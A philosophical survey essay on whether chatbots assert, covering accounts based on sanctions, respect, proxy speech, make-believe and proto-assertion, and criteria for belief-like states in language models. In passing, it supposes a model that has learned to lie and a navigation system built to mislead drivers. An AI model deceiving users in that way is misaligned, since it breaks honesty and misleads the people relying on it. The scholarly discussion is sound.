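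In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever ask what it takes to follow a norm and whether a machine can do it. They suspect that current theories of assertion are modelled too much on humans, and expect that a more abstract notion would fit machines. Williams and Bayne are doubtful, because someone would have to develop such a theory and then show that it is better than the existing ones.

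### Sanctions

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) explain being bound by a norm in terms of what happens to those who break it. They think that an asserter's outputs must have a descriptive function, meaning roughly that they are supposed to be true or informative, and that the people the asserter deals with must be able to sanction it.

A base model fails the first requirement because the only function of its outputs is to be a probable continuation of the text. If it receives a list of wrong answers to a geography quiz and adds another wrong answer, its output fulfills that function. Butlin and Viebahn allow that a fine-tuned model may meet the requirement if developers have trained it for correctness or for "groundedness", roughly whether reliable sources support its answers.

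They divide the second requirement, sanctionability, into three conditions:

1. The people who deal with the speaker keep track of its credibility.
2. The speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots meet the first condition, since users can learn how reliable a particular chatbot is. Some may also meet the second, because people's assessments of a model's answers shape it during fine-tuning. This influence is rather indirect, however, since a user who stops trusting a chatbot after a bad answer normally doesn't change its weights, though she can challenge the answer within the conversation.

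Butlin and Viebahn think current chatbots fail the third condition because they have no interests that a loss of credibility could harm. They do not give a full account of interests, but they suggest that to have them, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings. They see little reason to think either is true of current chatbots. Fine-tuned models may therefore meet the first requirement for assertion but fail the second.

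They defend the third condition by imagining a thermometer with a button that people can press when the reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It meets the first two conditions, since people keep track of its accuracy and their feedback changes how it works. But when it reads 19 degrees, it doesn't seem to assert that the room is 19 degrees, and pressing the button doesn't seem to sanction it.

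The thermometer example is a weak test of the third condition because the thermometer lacks so many other abilities. Williams and Bayne reply that it cannot explain or defend its readings, does not understand them in any robust sense, and never switches to another use of language, such as telling a story. If it could do all this, they think, we would be less confident that it asserts nothing.

A better test would keep these abilities and remove only the speaker's stake in being believed. Suppose a dying man tells his daughter where he buried some money. He will be dead by the time she digs, so her opinion of him can't harm him, but he has clearly made an assertion. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being people can sanction, even if nobody will get the chance. To rule out that answer, we would need a speaker who can explain and defend its claims but to whom nothing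 has ever mattered. No human is like that. A chatbot may be, but using one as the test case would assume an answer to the question at issue.

Schlangen (2025), in *Meaningful Interaction with Unreal Speakers?*, supports the condition with the principle that a commitment is real only if breaking it can have consequences for the speaker. These may range from mild annoyance to loss of freedom. He thinks a person can face them because she has reasons to care about herself, and that a chatbot has no such reasons. He concludes that chatbots produce only "loose talk".

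But users may abandon a bad chatbot, and its developers may retrain it. Schlangen considers these consequences and says they provide accountability "only in aggregate". If a chatbot gives a user the wrong capital for a country, she can't do much to it herself, but her complaint may help change a later version.

Whether retraining can substitute for sanctions depends on what sanctions are for. If they matter because they make speakers more reliable, it is hard to see why they must be bad for anyone. A person who fears losing her reputation becomes more careful, and retraining may achieve the same result without any fear. But if sanctions matter because they hold a speaker accountable to the person she misled, retraining is no substitute, since it corrects the chatbot without holding it accountable. The commitment account therefore gives good reason to accept the third condition, because it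 makes accountability part of assertion. Theories that define assertion by its function of informing people give the condition much less support.

### Cooperation and respect

Mahrad Almotahari argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that chatbots can't assert because they cannot respect the people they talk to. He follows Stephen Darwall, for whom respecting something means being disposed to give it proper weight when deciding what to do, and to act accordingly. A boxer can respect an opponent's left hook in this sense. "Discursive respect" is giving proper weight to what a conversational partner is trying to achieve, which often means getting things right for her.

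The argument has six steps, two of which are conclusions:

1. A cooperative speaker must have discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. They are therefore incapable of cooperative speech.
4. To assert, a speaker must be able to transmit knowledge in the way that the best examples of assertion do.
5. Only something capable of cooperative speech can transmit knowledge in that way.
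6. Present-day language models therefore cannot assert.

The first premise comes from Grice's view of conversation as a joint activity in which each person contributes what its purpose requires. In Almotahari's example, a speaker asks a lost stranger at a station whether he needs help. When he says yes, she replies that she was only curious and wishes him luck. She is being rude, and she has also failed to do what her question committed her to. The fourth and fifth premises allow for liars, who can assert because they exploit an ability that works properly in honest cases.

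Almotahari defends the second premise indirectly, by asking what we owe language models. Someone who benefits from another person's respect in a joint activity but gives none in return is taking advantage of that person. So if a chatbot had discursive respect for its user, the user would owe it the same respect. But a user who closes the tab while a chatbot is still answering doesn't owe it an apology, as she would if she walked away from a person who was still speaking. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot never had discursive respect for her. He suggests that we owe a speaker this respect only if disrespect could harm the speaker, for example by making it feel small.

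Almotahari uses the same argument to answer the enthusiast who says that chatbots at least make quasi-assertions, which pass on knowledge as assertions do. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, language models can't do it either, because they can't cooperate. If it doesn't, it is a different way of transmitting knowledge, perhaps closer to a reliable clock or an animal's alarm call. The enthusiast might then propose that chatbots have "quasi-respect", a state that plays the same role as discursive respect. Almotahari replies that any state playing that role would also oblige us to respect the chatbot in return, and we have no such obligation.

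The argument would also undermine the view that chatbots borrow the meanings of their words from the language community. Almotahari thinks membership of such a community enables someone to speak cooperatively with its other members. If language models can't speak cooperatively, he argues, they are not members in the relevant sense, so they can't refer to Peano or N'Djamena through membership.

A defender of chatbot assertion should deny the second premise. Darwall's definition of respect mentions only a disposition to weigh something properly and act on it, and a system might have that disposition even if nothing could harm it. We may have no need to apologise for closing the tab simply because doing so does the chatbot no harm. If so, the example shows only that we owe the chatbot nothing, and its answers may still take account of what the user wants to know.

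Almotahari could respond by defining "discursive respect" to include the obligation to reciprocate. That would secure the second premise but make the fifth much harder to accept. The user learns that N'Djamena is the capital because the answer is reliable and addresses her question. It is unclear why learning this in the way people learn from assertions should also depend on whether she owes the speaker anything.

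Almotahari's argument and the third of Butlin and Viebahn's conditions on sanctionability both depend on whether anything can be bad for a chatbot, and both have trouble with young children. Williams and Bayne doubt that losing credibility is bad for a young child in any robust sense, so she would seem to fail the third condition. Almotahari accepts that very young children don't assert in his technical sense, though he doesn't object to calling what they say "assertions" in everyday speech. But a father may well take his three-year-old's word that the dog is in the garden.

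## Proposals for a status between asserting and not asserting

A three-year-old who tells her father that the dog is in the garden fails several proposed requirements for assertion, yet he learns where the dog is from what she says. Chatbots are similarly hard to classify. They inform people, give reasons for their answers and take back their mistakes, as asserters do, but they may have no beliefs or intentions and nothing to lose by being wrong.

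People already distinguish a chatbot's claims from the lines of a story it writes. If it answers a question by naming Abéché as the capital of Chad, people say it "hallucinated", meaning it presented a falsehood as fact. Williams and Bayne point out that this complaint makes sense only if some outputs present things as facts and others don't. They think anyone who denies that chatbots assert should explain why they seem to, and anyone who says they do assert must answer the objections.

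### Speaking for someone else

People often act through others. Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, gives the example of a jury that announces its verdict through a foreperson. If a chatbot similarly spoke for a person or a company, the assertion would be theirs, even though the chatbot has no beliefs and can't be held to account.

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, developed this idea for earlier systems, such as programs that give driving directions. He uses the analogy of a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter, Lisa, to buy a bag of whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know what the flour will cost or which brands the shop has, so he leaves the details to Lisa. She has to find words that suit the situation, but if anyone asks why she bought whole wheat flour, Bart is the one who should answer. As Williams and Bayne read the example, Bart also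 makes the assertions and requests that Lisa utters.

On Nickel's account, the machine composes the message, but whoever is ultimately responsible for the message gives it the force of a claim or a promise. A mapping program can compose a message in this sense, such as directions for a route from Amsterdam to Irkutsk that perhaps no human has ever considered. A thermometer can't, because its designer can predict what it will show at any given temperature.

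Nickel also thinks that a machine's speech can be insincere, which Bernard Williams denied. Suppose a coffee retailer pays engineers to design a navigation system that sends drivers past its shops while claiming to give the fastest route. The system works as its designers intended, so its false claim is not the mere breakdown that Williams described. But the retailer and the engineers are surely the ones trying to deceive the drivers, so the example is better evidence that people can lie through a machine than that a machine can lie.

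Williams and Bayne object that most conversations with a chatbot have no clear principal, meaning a person or organisation in Bart's position. Lisa is on an errand for Bart, but a user who asks for the capital of Chad does so for her own reasons, and the company has no message about Chad that it wants to convey. Nobody at the company decided to tell her that the capital is N'Djamena, though that alone doesn't refute the proxy view, because Bart didn't choose Lisa's words either.

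An airline, by contrast, runs its chatbot to sell tickets, so if the chatbot quotes a fare, it is natural to say that the airline has told the customer the price. Nickel imagines an airline trying to disown the agreements its system made on a day when it had missed a price rise, and says that legal and institutional norms partly settle who is responsible in such cases. He allows that sometimes "nobody at all" is responsible. His view therefore doesn't imply that every chatbot output is someone's assertion, but for the same reason it may not help much with the answer "N'Djamena".

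Williams and Bayne borrow a second objection to the proxy view from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script only conveys that person's assertion. A spokesperson who may answer questions in her own words makes assertions herself, about what the person she represents believes. If a chatbot is like the script reader, the proxy view leaves out everything that distinguishes the chatbot from a talking clock. If it is like the spokesperson, it must meet the requirements that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

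If Lisa tells the shopkeeper that her father wants whole wheat flour, she seems to assert that he does, which is a problem for the proxy view. A defender of that view could reply that composing a message isn't the same as asserting it, since a speechwriter can write a politician's speech without asserting anything in it. But the politician reads the speech and decides to deliver it, while nobody at the company reads the model's answer about Chad and decides to send it.

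In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that being responsible for a product differs from being responsible for a statement. If a friend tells you that the bank is open on Sundays, she is responsible to you, and not to people in general, for the truth of what she said. Löhr imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, that keeps learning after its owner takes it home. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, he thinks the owner cannot hold Amazon responsible for that statement. Amazon would be responsible, however, if the device made racist remarks or kept making mistakes long after it should have learned better.

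This example depends heavily on the warning that the device needs time to learn, an excuse not available for a chatbot whose weights stay fixed. A company could also promise to take responsibility for every statement its chatbot makes, or a law could require it to. But it wouldn't follow that the company had made the statements, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having bitten anyone. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, similarly warn against holding people responsible for claims they have not asserted.

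### Make-believe

On Mallory's view, nobody has asserted anything, so he doesn't need to find a speaker. He uses Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, according to which something is fictional if a game of make-believe requires the players to imagine it. When children agree that the floor is lava, the game requires them to imagine that anyone who steps off the sofa will burn. The floor is a prop, a real object that helps determine what the players should imagine. A prop can be something nobody made for the purpose, so the actor playing Brutus could stab Caesar with a banana. In the same way, a user can imagine that a chatbot is telling her something even if nobody meant anything by the text.

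Mallory distinguishes games of make-believe that people play for the sake of the story from "prop-oriented" games, which they use to learn about real things. For example, someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot has to imagine Italy as a boot, and she learns where the town really is. Similarly, when Mallory asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and gets the answer "Ouagadougou", he imagines that Siri has told him this, but he learns what the capital really is.

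A user can also pass on information she gets from Siri. If she tells a friend "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", her remark about Siri is literally false on this view, because Siri doesn't say anything. Her friend can discard the pretence that Siri speaks and still find out when the film starts, which is what they care about.

Make-believe alone can't explain why the user gains knowledge, because people can also imagine that a Ouija board is answering them. Mallory compares a chatbot to a pocket calculator. He argues that to use a calculator, a person has to treat the marks on the screen as numerals and as an answer to her question, although the calculator doesn't know what numbers are. She can trust the answer because the marks reliably match the result she would get by doing the sum correctly. On this account, people use make-believe to interpret a machine's output, and they can learn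 from it because the machine is reliable.

Mallory mainly argues that the alternative requires people to be deluded. Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the early chatbot ELIZA, reported that his secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to it as it played a psychotherapist. He took this as a sign of delusional thinking. But if she believed that the program was an intelligent being, she should have been astonished that a new form of life was mainly interested in her relationships, and perhaps worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks she was more like a theatregoer who cries when a character dies.

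This is a plausible account of the secretary, but a user could also be neither deluded nor pretending. The user who asks about Chad may never have wondered whether anyone is speaking to her. A passenger who reads "Platform 4" on a departure board doesn't believe the board is talking to her, and she doesn't seem to be pretending that it is.

Mallory could reply that people gave the words on the board their meaning, whereas a chatbot's words literally have none. But the previous objections to that premise apply here too. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a chatbot's sentences have meanings and can be true or false, without assuming that the chatbot performs any speech act. If this is right, the user can understand the answer about Chad without pretending that it means something. She might still pretend that someone is asserting it, but she would not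 need to in order to learn from it.

Williams and Bayne object that fictionalism treats chatbots too much like calculators. Mallory accepts that there is no deep difference between the two. He compares advanced chatbots to modern video-game characters, which are more convincing than Pac-Man but no more real. Williams and Bayne think a chatbot really is closer than a calculator to being a language user, and doesn't just appear to be. The Pac-Man comparison works well for a character's sadness, since better animation doesn't make the character any sadder. It works less well for abilities such as explaining an answer or noticing that a user has misunderstood it. If a chatbot can actually do these things, a user who imagines that it can is imagining something true.

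Mallory limits his theory to the chatbots of 2023, and he allows that future systems might have the intentions he thinks speech requires. The theory also can't explain every kind of output. *Chatbot apologies* considers whether users might make believe that a chatbot is apologising, and finds this even less plausible than make-believe testimony. A user who stops pretending that the chatbot told her the capital of Chad still knows the capital, but very little of an apology is left once she stops pretending that the chatbot is sorry for its mistake.

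### Proto-assertion

Williams and Bayne begin their own proposal with a child learning to walk. Once she can take a few hesitant steps, she is no longer just crawling, but perhaps she can't quite walk yet. They suggest calling her a "proto-walker" and think speech develops in the same way.

When her parents ask a toddler what she did today, she might answer "zoo!" They know enough about her day to work out that she went to the zoo. Her answer seems to do the same job as her older brother's full sentence, but it is doubtful whether she meets the usual requirements on assertion:

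- She may only partly understand her words. She can say "dino!" when she points at a picture of a dinosaur, yet have a very confused idea of what a dinosaur is.
- Her ability to keep track of what other people think is still developing, as is her ability to form the attitudes that assertion may require.
- Experiments by Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello suggest that young children have a "rudimentary grasp" of the norms of assertion, but no more than that.
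- She learns when someone tells her "that's not a dinosaur, that's a rhinoceros", but she doesn't care about her reputation for accuracy as an adult does.

Williams and Bayne think that children acquire the abilities assertion requires bit by bit, so there is no moment when a child goes from asserting nothing to asserting fully. They call a child in between a proto-asserter, meaning that she has only some of the features of assertion, or has them only to a limited extent. They regard proto-assertion as distinct from assertion, much as toddling is distinct from walking. The related term "quasi-testimony", by contrast, seems to cover one kind of testimony.

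Williams and Bayne discuss the view that assertion is all-or-nothing, as promises and bets are. Nobody can half-promise to mow a lawn or partly bet on a horse. But the obligations that come with a formal commitment can apply in part. In many legal systems, a child who signs a contract with an adult can hold the adult to it, although the adult can't hold the child to it. The obligations that come with an assertion can presumably apply in part too.

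Williams and Bayne then argue that the objections to chatbot assertion mostly show that chatbots have the relevant features, such as understanding and belief-like states, to a partial degree. A chatbot may even grasp many concepts and the norms of assertion better than a young child does, and users can correct it, as parents correct a child. Williams and Bayne find it plausible that toddlers are closer to full assertion than chatbots are, and they accept that new findings about chatbots could overturn their verdict.

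*LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts* (2026) is much harsher, arguing that language models can't understand causal relations, that understanding other minds requires understanding causes, and that nothing can perform a speech act without understanding other minds. The first claim, which draws on the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is contentious, since the text that models learn from contains many reports of people changing one thing and observing what happened to another. The last claim may also be too strong, since a toddler can ask for a story by saying "book!" before she has much idea of what other people think.

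*Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* argues that chatbot outputs are better called simulations of assertion, because sophisticated behaviour alone can't show that something takes part in giving and asking for reasons. However, Williams and Bayne also appeal to experiments on models' internal states, and a system that merely imitated an asserter's sentences would not need states that resemble beliefs.

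### Is a chatbot on the way to asserting?

A toddler gradually learns to make full assertions with help from the people around her. Her parents treat "zoo!" as news before she can fully mean it that way. They ask which animals she saw, correct her if she gets them wrong, and blame her if she lies when she is older. The person who corrects her is often the one she misinformed. She comes to expect these responses and speaks accordingly.

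Developers also shape a chatbot with human feedback, but the resemblance is fairly superficial. The people who rank its answers during fine-tuning are mostly assessing samples and haven't relied on those answers for anything. A user who did rely on a wrong answer can usually correct the chatbot only within that conversation. Any lasting improvement comes from the developers and may appear only in a different model.

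A series of models may be moving toward being able to assert things, even if no single chatbot is, since later models are generally better at answering questions and explaining their answers. But a developer could eliminate almost every factual error without giving the chatbot any reason to care whether people believe it. Children tend to become more accurate and more accountable together, because people expect more of them as they become more capable.

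The definition of proto-assertion doesn't mention a path to full assertion, probably rightly. A child whose development stopped at the toddler stage could still tell her mother that she had been to the zoo, so a toddler's later abilities can't be what makes her a proto-asserter.

But even if the child has no stake in her credibility, she would still want her mother to understand her, and might cry if her mother thought she had said "shoe". There is much less reason to think that being misread matters to a chatbot. The comparison with children therefore gives good support to the claim that assertion comes in degrees, but little to the claim that chatbots have reached any particular degree of it. That depends on the features of chatbots themselves.

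Toddlers and chatbots also have such different features that calling both "proto-asserters" could mislead. A toddler who says that the dog is in the garden is plainly trying to tell her father something, though she can't explain how she knows it. A chatbot can give several reasons for thinking that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, but it is unclear whether it is trying to tell anyone anything. Someone who knew only that they were talking to a proto-asserter would not know which combination of features to expect.

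### Changing the concept of assertion

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever suggest keeping the claim that chatbots assert and changing the theory of assertion. They start from externalism, the view that what someone's words mean depends partly on things outside her, such as her surroundings and the history of the words. They think philosophers have built too many human peculiarities into this view and want to remove them by "anthropocentric abstraction", which means separating what is essential to communication from what merely happens to be true of people.

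Assertion might be possible without belief, just as flying is possible without flapping wings. Someone who had seen only birds might include flapping in their definition of flying, and would have to revise it after seeing an aeroplane.

The revised definition of flying is a good one because aeroplanes do travel through the air, which is what people cared about. It is harder to say what people care about in assertion. If they care only about getting information, a concept that requires neither belief nor accountability would preserve what matters. If they also want to hold speakers to their word, that concept would be too broad, like a definition of flying that includes falling. No one has yet developed the revised theory, so it is unclear which features it would keep.

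According to *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Cappelen and Dever went further in 2025 and argued that the philosophy of language needs a complete rethink. One of their reasons is that the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" seems to have its ordinary meaning when the chatbot Claude produces it. But if existing theories can explain that meaning, as the 2026 paper maintains, then it gives us no reason to revise the concept of assertion. To justify revising the concept, Cappelen and Dever would need to appeal to what chatbots do with their sentences.

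Löhr would rather broaden the concept of responsibility. He thinks we can't make sense of a chatbot's statements without holding someone accountable for them. In his view, the company isn't a suitable candidate, and neither is the chatbot as we now understand responsibility. He concludes that either chatbots don't really speak or we need a notion of responsibility that applies to them. He prefers the second option because he thinks the first would leave us with no way to describe what chatbots do. Fictionalism weakens this argument because it lets us describe conversations with chatbots in familiar terms without taking those terms literally.

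A broader notion of responsibility might require only that the speaker give reasons when challenged and correct its mistakes, which chatbots can often do. But a user who went to the bank on a Sunday because a chatbot told her it was open may reasonably want more than a correction, and it is hard to see what else the chatbot could offer her.

The four proposals give quite different accounts of what happens when the chatbot tells the user that the capital of Chad is N'Djamena.

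| Proposal | Who asserts it? | Who is answerable for it? | Is belief needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy-assertion (Nickel) | The person or company the chatbot speaks for, if there is one | That person or company, or else nobody | Not in the chatbot |
| Fictionalism (Mallory) | Nobody, though the user imagines that the chatbot does | Nobody, as its speaker | No, because no real assertion takes place |
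| Proto-assertion (Williams and Bayne) | The chatbot, in part | The chatbot, to a limited extent | Not full belief, but belief-like states count in its favour |
| Revised concept (Cappelen and Dever) | The chatbot | Depends on the revised concept | Depends on the revised concept, but probably not belief of a human kind |

Experiments on language models matter most for the proposal that chatbots proto-assert. If the company is asserting, or if nobody is, the chatbot's internal states matter to the user only as a guide to its reliability. Williams and Bayne think that chatbots may turn out to be "proto-believers", and that this would support treating them as proto-asserters. That support would be weak unless the chatbot's states played some of the roles that belief plays in a human speaker. When someone tells a friend that the capital of Chad is N'Djamena, her belief helps to explain why she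 says it, why she defends it against a mistaken objection, and why she would take it back if an atlas proved her wrong.

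## What a proto-belief would have to be

Williams and Bayne think chatbots may turn out to be proto-believers, but people have used "proto-belief" for at least two quite different things.

In psychology, *Revealing the Cognitive Neuroscience of Belief* (Connors and Halligan, 2022) uses "proto-belief" for a stage in forming a belief. Much of its evidence comes from delusions, such as the Capgras delusion, in which someone is convinced that an impostor has replaced a person he knows. Many patients with this delusion lack the usual bodily response to familiar faces. Suppose a man's wife suddenly feels like a stranger to him. He looks for an explanation, and each one he comes up with, such as that she is an impostor or that he is ill, is a proto-belief. He then judges these explanations by how well they account for the feeling and fit what he already believes. One that passes becomes a belief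 and starts to influence what he notices and remembers.

*A cognitive account of belief*, an earlier paper by the same psychologists, discusses whether people accept a proto-belief before they have checked it. On the "Cartesian" view, the man considers the idea of an impostor without accepting it until he has evaluated it. On the "Spinozan" view, he accepts it briefly as soon as he thinks of it, and can reject it only afterwards. Some experiments favour the Spinozan view. If it is right, a proto-belief of this kind would be a very short-lived belief.

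Other people use "proto-belief" for a lesser state that a creature has instead of a belief. The online essay *The concept of belief and the nature of abstraction* argues that full belief requires language, because language lets us use a piece of information in indefinitely many situations. A printer's "belief" that it is out of paper only makes it stop printing and turn on a light. A person who runs out of paper may buy more, put off her work or lose her temper. A dog is somewhere in between. It will look for a bone where it buried it, but it won't defend the spot unless it is hungry.

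A reader of the essay considers calling such animal states "proto-beliefs" but objects to the name. Intelligent primates gain a great deal by learning and influencing what others in their group think, and the reader argues that anything so useful deserves to be called a belief. The objection is a reasonable warning against adding "proto-" just because the creature isn't human. To justify the prefix, we have to identify something beliefs do that the state does not.

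For chatbots, "proto-belief" here means a state that is less than a belief. A chatbot's state concerning Chad's capital can be a proto-belief without developing into a belief, just as a dog's state can.

### Neighbouring notions

Stephen Stich calls a state "subdoxastic" if it helps to produce beliefs but isn't itself a belief. When someone sees that a cup is nearer than a plate, her visual system uses small differences between the images in her two eyes. She can't normally report those differences or use them to reason about anything else. A truth-sensitive state in a network could be similarly isolated. It might help a chatbot select the word "N'Djamena" but contribute nothing when the chatbot plans a trip to Chad.

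Tamar Gendler's "alief" is an automatic response that can conflict with what a person believes. Someone on a glass platform above a canyon may be sure it is safe and still tremble. An engineer's report may not stop the trembling, because an alief depends on association more than on evidence. If a chatbot produced "N'Djamena" only because the word often follows "the capital of Chad", its state would be more like an alief than a belief.

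Eric Schwitzgebel's "in-between" beliefs are closer to proto-beliefs. Someone who is gradually forgetting her old roommate's surname may recall it on some days and not on others, and there may be no simple answer to whether she still believes that was his surname. But she is an ordinary believer losing one belief, whereas a proto-believer might never have had a complete belief.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to "quasi-agents" with "quasi-beliefs". A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes it. If a chatbot gives prices in Central African francs because the user has mentioned living in N'Djamena, we can say that it quasi-believes she lives in Chad, whether or not it really believes this. People have quasi-beliefs too, because we can interpret their behaviour in the same way. The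 term "proto-belief", by contrast, implies something short of full belief.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, complains that this makes quasi-states too easy to have. ELIZA could be said to quasi-desire to know more about its user, yet ELIZA and a language model seem to differ in kind, not degree. Chalmers could reply that ELIZA's behaviour supports very few such interpretations, whereas a modern chatbot's supports many. But the complaint shows why interpretable behaviour isn't enough for a proto-belief. Two systems could give the same answers about Chad, one by looking them up in a list of prepared sentences and the other by using a state that also guides its reasoning.

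### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose criteria for deciding when a state inside a network is belief-like. They look inside because the usual ways of discovering what people believe don't work well on language models. One can offer a person a dollar if it rains or a dollar if it snows and see which bet she takes. One can also pay her for an accurate forecast. If she says that the probability of rain is *x*, she receives

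- 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it rains
- 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't

Suppose she is 70% confident of rain. She would earn 79 cents on average by saying 0.7 but only 70 by claiming to be certain, so she has a reason to be honest. A language model can't receive the money, and might not care about it if it could. But researchers can inspect and alter its activations far more precisely than they can a person's brain.

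The first criterion is accuracy, which means that the state should be right about most of the plain facts on which the model ought to have true beliefs. A state meets this criterion if it distinguishes "Paris is in France" from "Paris is in Peru" and does so for many similar pairs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare the researcher to someone interpreting an unknown language, who would start with sentences about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. They require accuracy because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs well. A particular belief can still be false, as long as enough of the others are true.

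Accuracy alone isn't enough to show that a state tracks truth, because most true, uncontroversial statements also share other properties, such as being easy to verify online and widely believed in the West. A state that tracked one of those properties would pass the same test. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the accuracy of some probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the statements included negations, so those probes were probably not detecting truth.

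Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If it represents "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also represent "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. Coherence applies to compound sentences too. Swapping the two halves of "Paris is in France and Proust was French" shouldn't change whether the state represents the sentence as true. Researchers can test coherence even when they don't know whether a claim is true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is 90% confident that it is even shouldn't also be 60% confident that it is odd.

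However, a coherent state may have little to do with the actual world, because a state that tracked what is true in some imaginary world would satisfy the same logical rules. Requiring accuracy as well as coherence rules out a world in which Paris is in Peru, but not one that differs from ours only on matters the researchers didn't check.

Uniformity requires the same kind of state to represent truth on different subjects. A pattern of activation meets this criterion if it represents truth for statements about cities, numbers and plants, but not if it represents truth for cities and falsehood for plants. Uniformity would let researchers find out what a model believes about subjects where they don't know the answers themselves. It isn't sufficient, because a pattern that is the same across subjects might indicate how familiar a sentence is rather than whether it is true.

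It is doubtful that belief requires uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein describe the uniformity criterion as pragmatic, and they accept that a model that tracked the truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though no single belief-like representation. If neuroscientists discovered that people store geography and arithmetic quite differently, we wouldn't conclude that people have no beliefs about one of them.

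The last criterion is that the model must use the state in a way appropriate to belief when it produces its output. Suppose a user wants to save money and asks whether to buy a record player for $50 or a similar one for $75. The model recommends the first. Researchers then alter the model's internal state so that it represents the claim "75 is larger than 50" as false instead of true. If the model now recommends the $75 record player because it is "cheaper", that is evidence that it was using the state to give its advice. If the recommendation doesn't change, the model may not have been using the state.

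Networks also use many states that aren't beliefs. A state that represents "people" as plural makes "are" a more likely next word than "is", but it isn't a belief about people. Testing for use is harder with beliefs than with grammar, because a belief's effects depend on other things, such as the system's goals. True beliefs would be as useful to a chatbot that aimed to mislead its user as to an honest one.

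Herrmann and Levinstein treat all four criteria as matters of degree, and think that the better a state meets them, the more useful it is to describe it as belief-like. This fits the idea of a proto-belief. But even a state that met all four fairly well might represent what people generally say about Chad, since what they say is usually accurate and is very useful for predicting text. To believe that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad, a model has to take it to be the capital, not merely represent that people say it is.

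### Taking something to be true

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a language model might only carry information, as snow does when it holds animal tracks. We can learn about the local wildlife from the tracks, though the snow knows nothing about wildlife. The comparison is a reply to the argument that language models must have beliefs because they know a lot, and to know something is to believe it.

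A state can represent the world without being a belief. According to Hofweber and colleagues, truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone imagines that she is the head chef at a French restaurant and she isn't, there is nothing wrong with what she imagines. But if she believes it, she is mistaken, and her belief is defective as a belief even if it makes her more confident in the kitchen.

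They argue that a base model has no states with this standard, because its states only have to serve text prediction, as its outputs do on Butlin and Viebahn's account. The model may build a picture of the world because that makes prediction easier. But if a simpler and less accurate picture predicted the text just as well, nothing would be wrong with it by that measure.

If developers fine-tune a model by rewarding truthful answers, its states may acquire the further function of being true. Hofweber and colleagues think that connecting the model to a camera, or training it on text chosen for being true, might have the same effect, though training it on text that just happened to be true would not. They admit that fine-tuning is imperfectly linked to truth because it depends on human ratings.

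The contrast with base models is open to doubt. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that evolution favoured people who left descendants, and that people track the truth because it helps them do so. If a process that rewards reproduction can produce states that are supposed to be true, Hofweber and colleagues would need to explain why a process that rewards prediction couldn't.

We can also distinguish believing from imagining by what a state does now, whatever its history. Suppose a chatbot is writing a story in which Abéché is the capital of Chad, and represents it as the capital while it writes. If the user interrupts to ask where her embassy is likely to be, the chatbot should answer N'Djamena. A chatbot that does this reliably uses what it takes to be true differently from what it is only supposing.

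A proto-belief is also different from a weak belief. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain has an ordinary belief, held with moderate confidence. A proto-belief lacks some of the functions of belief, but it might still be very strong in a model.

It isn't obvious how to measure strength of belief in a language model. The network assigns probabilities to words, and the probability that a text continues with "N'Djamena" isn't the probability that N'Djamena is the capital. Hofweber and colleagues suggest asking the model "Is it the case that *p*?" and adding up the probabilities of all the ways it might agree, as(*p*), and all the ways it might disagree, ds(*p*). Its degree of belief, or credence, is then

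cr(*p*) = as(*p*) / (as(*p*) + ds(*p*))

If the model has a 60% chance of agreeing with a claim, a 15% chance of disagreeing and a 25% chance of avoiding the question, its credence in the claim is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.15), or 80%. The formula assumes that the model has beliefs and answers according to them. If the model has learned to lie, the formula measures what it tends to say instead of what it believes.

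### Revision and persistence

In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan warned that words such as "knows" and "believes" encourage us to see language models as more like people than they are. He later explained that we ordinarily apply "believes" to agents that interact with the world and can check their beliefs against it. A language model by itself doesn't do this, but he thinks the word becomes more appropriate when the model is part of a system that uses tools, takes in images or controls a robot.

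This is a good reason to treat a chatbot that can consult an atlas differently from one that can't. Still, senses and a body may not be necessary. A prisoner who had contact with the outside world only by letter could change his mind about Chad when a friend wrote to correct him. The important condition seems to be that something outside the system can show that its state is wrong, and that the state then changes.

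A proto-belief should also update consistently. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021) proposed that a believer should be sensitive to new information and show some logical consistency, so that changing one belief changes those that follow from it and leaves unrelated ones alone. If a chatbot learned that Chad had moved its government to Abéché, it should direct diplomats there and still give Lima as the capital of Peru.

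The standard Bayesian rule makes this precise. If someone learns *E* and nothing stronger, her new credence in any claim *H* should equal her old credence in *H* on the assumption that *E* is true:

P₁(*H*) = P₀(*H* | *E*)

Herrmann and Levinstein mention this rule but don't make it a fifth criterion. They are unsure how closely a model's states at different times have to fit together, and note that philosophers disagree about this even for people.

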